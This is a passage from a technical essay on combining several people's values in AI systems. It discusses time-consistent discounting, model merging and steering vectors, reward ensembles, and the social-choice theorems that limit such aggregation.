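- The rule works for any individual preferences that meet the first two conditions, and everyone's preferences can make a difference to the result.

No group preference can meet all four conditions if it depends only on the present state. The first two imply that the value of an action followed by a plan equals an immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of the plan. By Harsanyi's theorem, the first and third imply that the group's value is a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's values, with the same weights in every state.

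Now compare two plans that begin with the same action. Let D_A be how much better the rest of the first plan is than the rest of the second for Ana, judged when it begins, and let D_B be the same for Ben. The immediate rewards cancel. If we add Ana's and Ben's values as they stand today, the group's preference for the first plan is

w_Aγ_A D_A + w_Bγ_B D_B.

If we instead add their values as they will stand tomorrow and then apply the group's own discount factor γ_G, it is

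γ_G(w_A D_A + w_B D_B).

The two must be equal for every pair of plans. If Ana finds the later parts of two plans equally good and Ben doesn't, then D_A is zero, so γ_G must equal γ_B. If only Ben finds them equally good, γ_G must equal γ_A. γ_G can't equal both if Ana's and Ben's discount factors differ.

### A reward that needs memory

The proof assumes that the weights are the same in every state, whatever has happened before. Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history, multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor after every step. In year five, Ana's weight is 0.59 and Ben's is 0.03, so the system carries out its original plan.

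Pitis tests the remedy on someone balancing work and play. A day of play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work brings a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives the following values.

| Plan | Value today |
| --- | --- |
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

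The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if she adds the values from scratch tomorrow, she gets the same table and plays again, so she ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Under Pitis's rule, the weights after one day of play are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so she starts working.

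The combined reward is then no longer Markovian, meaning it depends on more than the present state and action. For example, the same day of play earns less the second time. Adding one running number for each person to the description of the state makes the reward Markovian again, so the system doesn't have to store its whole history.

When every discount factor is constant, a system can account for differences in patience by tracking how much time has passed. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study systems that maximise the sum of several principals' discounted rewards. In their example, a hotel earns each of its two owners $3 million a year. Renovating it would cost each owner $1 million in the year they do it and bring each $6 million a year from then on. One owner has a discount factor of 2/3 and the other 1/3. Their discounted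 earnings depend on how long they wait to renovate.

| Years before renovating | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Waiting two years is best. A manager who recalculated each year with equal weights would always find that waiting two more years was best, and so would never renovate. A manager without a clock could renovate with some fixed chance each year, but the total would reach only about 13.7. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a clock that counts steps is always enough to maximise the sum, and that a computer can find the best strategy efficiently unless some discount factors are extremely close together. Finding the best strategy that uses no memory, by contrast, is computationally hard.

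Economists have found a similar way around this problem. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026), which studies how a firm should pay shareholders who differ in patience, cites proofs that almost any group preference that respects unanimity and has no dictator will lead the group to reverse its plans. But *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) notes that Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal avoided this result by requiring only that the planner stick to its plans. The planner can then use different weights at different dates, as Pitis's rule does. The issue also arises in current AI research, where *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), which presents a way to train AI agents that use software tools, allows each objective its own discount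 factor.

### How long the first plan should bind

Critch's rule and Pitis's can be combined. When principals differ in both beliefs and patience, each principal's weight after t steps is the original weight times γⱼᵗ times Pⱼ(h). The patience factor, γⱼᵗ, is easier to justify than the belief factor, Pⱼ(h). Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler observe that people generally accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, whereas a trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is mistaken. Favouring Ben in the early years and Ana later is closer to a trade based on tastes, because both can gain by their own standards without either being wrong about anything.

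After twenty years, Ana's weight would be more than 100,000 times Ben's. Ben accepted this when year twenty hardly mattered to him, but when that year arrives, it will matter to him as much as today does now. Pitis accepts that a perfectly consistent plan lets the preferences people had at the start decide everything afterwards. Declaring a single discount factor correct for everyone would avoid the conflict, but it would override one of the preferences the system was meant to serve.

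Pitis's compromise, called historical discounting, gradually brings the original weights back. At each step, the system blends the weight it has carried forward with a fresh one, in shares of η and 1 − η. At η = 1 it follows the first plan forever, and at η = 0 it starts over at every step. Pitis tests this on a person who gradually comes to want a day of play every ten days. Judged by her preferences on the first day, the plans are worth 3.20 at η = 1, 3.11 at η = 0.9 and 2.64 at η = 0. At η = 0.9, she plays once, works for fourteen days and then plays every tenth day, as she has by then come to prefer. This plan is worth only slightly less than the first plan because her first-day preferences give distant days so little weight.

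## Whether values add inside trained models

A trained language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, so anyone can average two models of the same design number by number. Since 2023, researchers have averaged models trained on different values, and the result often behaves like a compromise. This suggests, but does not establish, that values add inside a neural network.

There are three separate claims here. The first is that a model has an internal direction that tracks how good something is. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, and a direction is a way of shifting them. The second is that mixing two trained models gives a model with mixed behaviour. The third is that Ana's values and Ben's values add. Experiments on networks can test the first two, but even if both are true, the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities could still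 be meaningless. Similarly, being able to move a thermostat smoothly between Ana's favourite temperature and Ben's doesn't determine which temperature they should choose.

### Averaging weights

Developers who want a model for every trade-off between several rewards can choose weights μ₁, …, μₙ, train a model on μ₁R₁ + … + μₙRₙ, and start again for the next set of weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheaper way. They trained one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averaged the models:

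θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ.

Here θᵢ is the full list of weights of the model trained on reward Rᵢ, and the λ's are shares that sum to one. Changing the shares requires no further training.

A network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights, so the average could easily have been useless. The method relies on two working hypotheses. The averaged model should do at least as well on every reward as the separate models do on average:

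Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙRₖ(θₙ).

The averaged models should also cover the best trade-offs that this kind of training can reach. Both hypotheses held fairly well when Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7b to summarise news, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The shared starting model matters, because the inequality fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

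An imaginary model with a single weight θ shows how averaging weights combines values. Let R₁ = −θ² and R₂ = −(θ − 1)², so that the specialists have weights of 0 and 1. Their average, 0.5, is also the best weight for R₁ + R₂, so averaging the models is equivalent to adding the rewards. Doubling R₂ leaves the second specialist at 1 and the average at 0.5, but moves the best weight for the sum to 2/3. Averaging weights therefore matches adding rewards at only one exchange rate between them, which depends on how steeply each reward falls away from its peak and not on how much anybody cares about it. Real training also limits how far a model drifts from its starting point, so a larger reward may push its model further, which makes the implied exchange rate even harder to work out.

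Rame and colleagues let the user choose the λ's by trying several mixtures and keeping the one that scores best by her own standard. That works well for one person with several objectives, but Ana and Ben would keep different mixtures.

### How close a mixture comes

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared merged models with models trained directly for the same trade-off. They used a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that mixes two objectives in a chosen proportion. DPO trains a language model on preferences between pairs of answers, without first fitting a separate reward model for those preferences. They trained Alpaca-7B with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on helpfulness, and the rest on harmlessness. For each weight in between, such as 0.3, they merged the two neighbouring models and measured how far the result was from a model trained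 at that weight. They also tried using the nearest already trained model instead of merging.

| Method | Average gap in helpfulness | Average gap in harmlessness | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 1.69 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.40 |

Merging came closest to direct training overall, with no detectable difference in five of ten comparisons. At a weight of 0.9, though, the merged model missed the helpfulness score by a wide margin. Each model was trained only once, and the merged neighbours were already similar, which makes this an easier test than merging a purely helpful model with a purely harmless one.

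Tsoi and Dönmez also looked at which objectives conflict. In data rated by people, the more helpful answer was the less correct one in about 3 per cent of pairs, and training improved both scores at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77 per cent of pairs, and no weight improved both. In data rated by GPT-4, helpfulness conflicted with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following in only 16 to 19 per cent of pairs, but no weight improved both objectives there either. Much of that conflict seems to have been spurious. The trained models had started to write long, repetitive answers, and when the researchers suppressed the repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A drop in one score after training on another is therefore weak evidence that two values clash.

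### Merging values that conflict

Researchers also merge models to combine skills, and they can hope the merged model will have every skill in full. But *Merge and Guide* (2025) points out that objectives often conflict. For example, a complete answer is likely to include something irrelevant, and a strictly relevant one may leave something out, so no merged model can be best at both completeness and relevance.

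How badly two objectives interfere in training depends partly on their units. According to a result in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a small training step changes the average score on objective m by about

η × Cov(rₘ, w),

where η is the step size, w is the weight that training puts on each answer, and the covariance measures how far rₘ and w rise and fall together. Suppose w is r₁ + r₂, each reward has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.8. Then r₁ changes in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and so does r₂, so both improve. If we double r₂, the change in r₁ becomes 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and training now makes the first objective worse. Variance normalisation would prevent this with two rewards, since a correlation can't be lower than −1, but choosing it is still a decision about how much each objective should count.

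Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to reduce interference before merging. They write the merged model as

θ = θ_base + ω₁v₁ + … + ωₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is the change in the weights produced by training on value i alone. They train these changes one after another, and each time add a penalty for statistical dependence on the earlier ones. This is the decorrelation. What they call extrapolation is letting every ω range from 0 to 1 on its own, instead of making the ω's sum to one. An equal average of two unrelated changes of the same length is only 71 per cent as long as either, so ordinary averaging weakens the training. Finally, they test many combinations and keep those that no other combination beats on every value.

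They tested this on LLaMA2-7B with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two small reward models scored the answers.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither step | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Extrapolation only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Decorrelation only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both steps | 1.66 | 0.61 |

On this dataset and a second one about safety, the method also reached better trade-offs than rewarded soups, DPO with linearly weighted losses, and a multi-objective form of DPO.

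The gains are large, but the explanation for them is less convincing. Xu and colleagues measure interference between two objectives by multiplying their gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights), and they treat a large product as a bad sign. But a large positive product means that a step that helps one value also helps the other, so penalising all dependence can remove useful overlap along with the conflict. Decorrelating the weights also cannot make the values themselves agree. If someone asks for help with something dangerous, the most helpful answer still differs from the most harmless one. The method returns a set of models and does not choose among them.

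Some merged models perform worse than every model that went into them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. A plain average of the four had a mean score of 46.36 across five benchmarks, compared with 41.18 for the original model and 42.28 for ordinary DPO. But its score on a test of following exact instructions fell from 39.74 to 34.94, even though one of the four had been trained for instruction-following. Kim and Lee's own merging rule, which weights each of the four models separately at every coordinate, initially produced a mean score of only 35.70, and the win rate on open-ended requests fell from 29.8 per cent to 0.3. Further DPO training after the merge raised the mean score to 46.39, and also training the merged model to match the four models' combined predictions raised it to 49.02.

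Kim and Lee also found that the four values' gradients did not all have the same sign at about 71 per cent of the coordinates they checked. If coin tosses had set the signs, the figure would be 87.5 per cent, so the gradients conflicted less than they would by chance. Every pair of gradients pointed broadly the same way, so, as Kim and Lee note, a small enough step could have improved all four values at once.

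### Adding steering vectors

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. To make a steering vector vₖ for a trait, researchers take the average activation over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. To steer for several traits, they add the vectors to the current activation h:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ,

where the α's set the strengths.

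*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with such sums. In Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions.) If all the vectors have length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation only 0.55 along each vector, while adding the second pair moves it 1.46. Lengths also differ, by a factor of up to 2.8 in another set of traits. If two vectors that unequal had a cosine of −0.45, adding both would move the activation backwards along the shorter one by 0.26 of its length, so the model would show less of that trait than without steering. Ghasemi and colleagues instead rotate the activation towards a combined target. In three models, this gave stronger and more even control than adding vectors.

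*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) explains another problem. Each vector comes from an unsteered model, so once one vector has shifted the activations, the next may no longer point towards its trait.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhyme, and combined up to four in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They compared four methods, including applying each vector at a different layer and removing the overlap between vectors. With every method, the traits became much weaker as they added vectors. By contrast, *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that plain addition works reliably for language, conciseness and willingness to answer forbidden requests, if each vector is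 applied at the right layer and strength. Addition worked best when the vectors were nearly at right angles, which makes sense for largely unrelated traits.

Values are seldom so unrelated. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) removes the overlap between vectors before adding them, which generally helps. But this can't separate two values if the training examples don't distinguish them. For warmth and sycophancy, even examples written to show only one often showed both, and hardly any were warm without being sycophantic.

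The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for 20 of these values. The similarities between the vectors partly matched the circle, with a rank correlation of up to 0.51 in Qwen3.5-9B before instruction training and 0.33 after it. With the methods that matched best, steering towards one value also strengthened compatible values and suppressed opposing ones. If the vectors formed a perfect circle, they would sum to zero, so steering equally towards all 20 values would have no effect.

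Prompting runs into the same difficulty. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to express or reject several values at set strengths. Pairs of similar values combined roughly by addition, but when two values were opposed, one usually dominated. For example, when models were prompted to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, conformity fell sharply while hedonism fell less or even rose slightly. With five values at once, the one with the strongest positive target largely determined the result. The researchers scored each value from −10 to 10, but they fitted each scale separately and warn that scores are not comparable between values.

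Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, come closest to finding something inside a model that adds. They give each of ten values a number λ, called a loading, on a shared internal axis, and predict how a conflict between values i and j will turn out from

(λᵢ − λⱼ) × z,

where z is the position of the model's current activation on that axis. In Qwen2.5-7B, they built a steering direction for each of eight pairs using only data about other pairs. Steering one way and then the other shifted the judged balance between the two values by 42.8 points on average, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random ones.

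This is evidence of shared structure. But since all the pairs use nearly the same axis, the loadings only had to determine which way to steer along it. The axis mostly separates helpfulness and autonomy from protective values such as privacy and fairness. The method was much less reliable between two protective values, and with few linking pairs in the data, it put honesty and privacy in the wrong order. The loadings also describe how a model resolves conflicts, and Ana or Ben might resolve them differently.

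### Reward features shared between users

A model can represent different people more directly if their rewards share features. The reward for user u is then

r_u(y) = w_u₁φ₁(y) + … + w_uₖφₖ(y),

where the φ's measure features of answer y, such as accuracy or brevity, and are the same for everyone. Only the weights w are personal, so the system has to learn just k numbers about a new user. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on LessWrong, cites one such system, from the paper *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. It splits preferences into 2,048 directions at right angles to each other and uses each as a separate reward. Among the first hundred directions, most of those that performed well came before the fortieth. The system adapts to a user by reweighting the directions, without further training.

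Addition is exact here, because averaging two users' rewards gives the same function as averaging their weights. If every user's weights favour one answer over another, the averaged weights do too. By contrast, the single pooled linear model ranked answer S below R even though all three annotators preferred S.

There is still no common unit, though. Doubling all of Ben's weights, like doubling his utilities for the budget, would leave his own ranking of answers unchanged but could change which answer has the highest average score.

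### Whether values must be low-dimensional

Shared features save effort only if there are few of them. The LessWrong post argues that human values must depend on a small number of shared features if anyone is to learn them. On its account, evolution could influence motivation only through a few narrow channels, so a few underlying quantities drive what people want. The inconsistency of human values would then be a sign of compression, which would be good news for alignment.

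The numerical part of the argument uses a bound that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved for inverse reinforcement learning. A system can learn to do nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, from m demonstrations if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where k is the number of reward features, ε the tolerated error, δ the chance of failure and γ the discount factor. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the bound gives these numbers of demonstrations:

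| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking about 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| Looking about 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that if learning complex values takes 20 billion demonstrations, "we are doomed", but that a few dimensions might be manageable. However, the theorem only gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient, and fewer may be enough. Even for values with ten features, the same formula gives 120 million demonstrations over the longer horizon, yet people get a fair idea of a friend's values from far fewer.

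There is better evidence that models handle values with few internal directions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), two dimensions captured 72.5 per cent of the variation among the directions for ten of Schwartz's values. A commenter on the post added that models trained to write bad code also start giving false medical advice, and that this change is often controlled by one or a few directions.

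Another commenter objected that a direction in a model only points to a concept, which the rest of the network encodes. A model probably has only one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The same goes for goodness, so the number of directions is poor evidence of how much data a system needs to learn what goodness is. The first commenter largely accepted this, but still guessed that fewer than ten dimensions would explain most of the variation in how people judge actions. The objector also doubted that simple reward circuits in the brain imply simple values, because what a person comes to value depends on a long and complicated life too.

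The objection seems right about learning values from scratch. It matters less for a system built on a language model, which already has the concepts and only has to learn how Ana and Ben weigh them. A few shared dimensions would make that faster, though Ana and Ben could still be at opposite ends of the same dimension.

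## Properties and forms of a combined representation

If Ana and Ben are at opposite ends of a dimension, a system that serves both has to store something about each of them and act on it. It could store one averaged function, both functions, or a record of how people voted on each pair of options. Nine properties matter in choosing between these forms, and each has a simple test.

- Same verdict after rescaling: double Ben's utilities, or make any other admissible transformation, and check that the ranking stays the same.
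- Unanimity: find two options that everyone ranks the same way, and check that the group does too.
- Equal treatment: swap Ana's values with Ben's, and check that the result stays the same.
- Stability when options are added: add a paraphrase of one answer, or a plan nobody would choose, and check that the other options keep their order.
- Coherence under risk: mix two options with the same chance of a third, and check that their order survives.
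- Stability over time: check that the system will still want to carry out today's plan next year if it learns nothing new.
- Room for gaps: slightly improve one of two options that are hard to compare, and check that the system doesn't have to prefer it.
- Learnability: check that two populations that need different verdicts would not produce the same data.
- Traceability: check that Ben can find out how his values counted, and what would have changed the verdict.

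Not everyone wants all nine. Diamond would give up coherence under risk for the sake of fair lotteries. Someone who can measure how much Ben cares will want the verdict to change if his stakes turn out to be twice as large.

### Which properties conflict

Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem shows that no rule without a dictator can always produce a complete ranking that stays the same when individual utilities are rescaled, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options independently of the others. Normalisation, for example, fails the last condition, because adding or removing an option can change how two others are ranked.

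Leaving gaps in the group's ranking only postpones the conflict until somebody has to choose. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) points out that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to incomplete rankings, so a group can rank only the pairs of options that everyone ranks the same way. But it also cites a 2009 theorem by Pini and others, which shows that dictatorship returns if every ranking must have a top or a bottom option. Ana and Ben's unanimous ranking has neither, because they disagree about every pair of plans.

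*Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) cites Sen's Pareto extension rule as an escape from Arrow's theorem. The rule treats every disputed pair as a tie. Plan Y ties with X, and X ties with a lottery that offers a 45 per cent chance of X and a 55 per cent chance of Z. But Y ranks above that lottery, because Ana and Ben both prefer Y, so these "ties" are really gaps in the ranking.

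Other conflicts involve risk and time. According to Harsanyi's theorem, a complete combined ranking that respects unanimous preferences and is coherent under risk must follow a weighted sum of people's utilities. Under Pitis's theorem, though, when people differ in patience, no such sum is also stable over time unless its weights depend on the past.

The available data also limit what a combined representation can capture. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but hurts the poorer pupils a great deal. They prove that for any method that learns one score per answer from comparisons,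 there is some population for which the scores don't rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

A rule can also meet formal conditions and still be impossible to run on the available data. Picking a random person and giving that person's favourite answer meets all four conditions that Kim and colleagues set. It respects unanimity, never penalises an answer for rising in someone's ranking, gives each answer a chance that matches its share of supporters, and limits what a group can gain by lying. But this rule can't be run on pairwise comparisons, because they don't reveal people's favourites.

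Traceability is harder to achieve than it looks, because people care how others reach a decision as well as what they decide. Suppose a town wants residents to vote on where a park goes and engineers to decide how to mend a bridge. A model trained to reproduce past decisions might match every one without consulting anybody. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, prove a formal version of this. For some requirements, a rule can produce the only permitted outcome in every case and still break the requirement, because it also covers the method.

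Every rule drops at least one condition, but designers usually leave this implicit. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends that they state which condition their rule drops.

### Sets of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to say which of two options she prefers. They mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" for such cases but didn't develop it. The economist Robert Aumann took up the problem in 1962. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) recounts that he found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

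Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied the missing theorem. They keep transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but allow gaps. For any preferences that meet these conditions, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. If U needs only one function, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem again.

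The idea behind the proof is geometric. Each lottery is represented as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. By independence, whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the direction of the change from q to p. For example, if moving 10 per cent of the probability from Z to Y is an improvement, it is an improvement however the other 90 per cent is distributed. Combining two acceptable changes gives another acceptable change, so the acceptable directions form a cone, and by continuity the cone includes its boundary. Every such cone is the overlap of a collection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the changes that don't lower the expected value of one function, and these functions make up U.

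*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) shows that the theorem holds for lotteries with finitely many possible results, given a suitable form of continuity, if the outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It fails for larger collections of outcomes, such as all the points on a line.

Suppose U contains Ana's utility function and Ben's. None of the three plans then ranks above another, but Y ranks above the 45–55 lottery between X and Z. A group with a complete ranking that put Y above this lottery would also have to put Y above X or above Z, siding with one person against the other. Using a set of utility functions avoids this. The group then prefers Y to the lottery without preferring Y to either plan the lottery could produce. This accurately describes Ana and Ben, though it looks odd, because both prefer Y to the lottery but each would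 be pleased with one of its results.

Many sets represent the same preferences. We can multiply any member by a positive constant or add a constant to it, so doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change the preferences represented. We can also add a weighted average of the members, since it will agree with them whenever they all agree. Unfortunately, this means the set doesn't record how many people hold each view, so one Ana and a million Bens produce the same set as one Ana and one Ben.

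A group that can agree on more can use a smaller set. For example, Sen's partial comparability limits the exchange rates between people's utilities to a range. If the multiplier for Ben's utilities lies between 1 and 1.4, the set needs only the sums for 1 and 1.4, because every sum in between is a mixture of those two.

Values can also be added when some options are left unranked. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem in which each person's utility may be a list of numbers, and some pairs of lists are unranked. Suppose Maya's lists for security and interest are (8, 4) for law and (4, 8) for philosophy, and her partner's are (5, 9) for Maya choosing law and (3, 4) for her choosing philosophy. The sums are (13, 13) for law and (7, 12) for philosophy, so law ranks higher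 for the couple, although Maya couldn't rank the two careers for herself. Each entry still needs a unit that both people share.

Adding up the functions in a set gives a single function that agrees with the set wherever the set ranks two options. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), a draft of the 2004 paper, proves that such a function exists under the theorem's conditions. It also explains that maximising this function leads to one option that no other option beats, but that nobody can work out from the function which pairs of options the set left unranked. Any sum that gives Ana and Ben positive weights agrees with their set in this way, and nothing in the set favours one choice of weights over another.

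### Ensembles that reproduce the split

A single reward model also discards the size of a disagreement. *AllotNet* (2026), which models judgements about humanitarian aid, warns that fitting one reward across many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several weighted reward models and treating them as voters. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers y and y′, the weighted share of models that score y above y′ equals the share of people who prefer y.

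In the example with 20 annotators, seven ranked the three answers A-B-C, five A-C-B and eight B-C-A. An ensemble of three reward functions with those rankings, weighted 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4, is perfectly calibrated. It correctly predicts 60 per cent support for A over B, whereas the single Bradley–Terry model predicted 52 per cent. An ensemble can also reproduce a Condorcet cycle, which no single set of scores can.

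Giving each person a reward function would always achieve perfect calibration, but it would take far too many models. Much smaller ensembles come close. Suppose we pick k people at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the average squared difference between the ensemble's share and p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of k people must do at least as well as the average choice. So 25 functions are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

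Nobody can observe people's full reward functions, though, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Halpern and colleagues use an approximate one:

1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who chose each answer, not just on the majority's choice.
2. Work out how far the ensemble so far is from the true share on each pair.
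3. Train another model on the remaining error, adjust all the weights, and repeat.

Researchers built ensembles of eight models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets, three with human annotators and one scored by other models. Ensembles of two to four models matched the observed share of preferences for each answer more closely than any single model that picks one answer per pair could. The gains levelled off at about six models.

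That comparison favours the ensembles more than it appears to. If 70 per cent of people prefer an answer, a model that casts a single vote has a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09. But a Bradley–Terry model, like an ensemble, predicts shares, and it could predict 70 per cent. The stronger argument for an ensemble is that each member has a consistent ranking, which developers can use to train a separate language model.

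The members of an ensemble may not correspond to any real group. Different mixes of rankings can produce the same vote shares. As Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, an ensemble can therefore be perfectly calibrated even if no annotator shares any of its members' rankings.

The researchers also show how to remove outliers without losing too much calibration. Outliers are members that disagree with the population far more often than the best single reward function does. Removing them could exclude views that almost everyone finds abhorrent, but it can also exclude the views of ordinary minorities. Suppose 90 per cent of people always choose one way and 10 per cent the other. The majority's function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 10 per cent of the time, and the minority's 90 per cent. If the cut-off is five times the lowest rate, or 50 per cent, the minority's function is removed.

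### A spread of scores

Distributional preference learning keeps one model but has it predict a range of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer a gets an average score mₐ and a spread sₐ. The predicted chance that somebody prefers a to b is

Φ((mₐ − m_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model predicts that 76 per cent will prefer a. If both spreads are 3, it predicts 59 per cent. The spread represents disagreement, not a shortage of data, so it doesn't vanish as more comparisons come in.

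Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without labelling which of the two criteria the annotators had used for each comparison. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model detected the conflict between the criteria without those labels.

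They then used the spread to choose more cautiously, ranking answers by the bottom 1 per cent of their predicted scores. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The results below are for a version that predicts a probability for each of several possible scores.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
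| --- | --- | --- |
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread, ranked by bottom 1 per cent | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread helped only when the researchers also used it cautiously. The models date from 2023, and the test measured which answers the reward models preferred, not how a chatbot trained on them behaved. The test also involved two criteria, one of which justified caution. Where people just have different tastes, the same rule would steer a model away from anything controversial.

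The method also doesn't record who holds which view. The formula treats the scores of a and b as independent draws, as if a different person had judged each answer. The method can therefore show that an answer is divisive, but not whether the people who dislike it also dislike another answer.

### The forms compared

A table of pairwise preferences preserves the vote shares, including any cycles. The table grows quickly, since 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. In practice, a network therefore has to predict most of the entries. Weights with memory consist of a weighted sum and one running number for each person.

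The comparison below assumes that the weights in a sum don't depend on the list of options, and that people always pick the answer they prefer. If people make more mistakes when they like two answers almost equally, the vote shares also depend on how strongly they prefer one answer to the other.

| Property | Weighted sum | Weights with memory | Set of functions | Pairwise table | Calibrated ensemble | Spread of scores |
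| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same verdict after rescaling | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes, judged at the start | Yes | Yes | If the fit is exact | Not guaranteed |
| Equal treatment | If the units are fair | At the start | Yes, but numbers don't count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stability when options are added | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for existing entries | If the fit is exact | No |
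| Coherence under risk | Yes | Yes, judged at the start | Yes, with gaps | No | Not covered | Only if ranked by average |
| Stability over time | If beliefs and patience match | Yes | With a record of refused options | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Room for gaps | No | No | Yes | Shows only disagreement | Shows only disagreement | Shows only disagreement |
| What the system must learn | Utilities in a common unit | The same, plus beliefs and patience | Choices among gambles | Votes on pairs | Several votes on each pair | Votes on pairs |
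| Traceability | Person by person | Person by person | Person by person | Vote shares | Vote shares | Only that people disagree |

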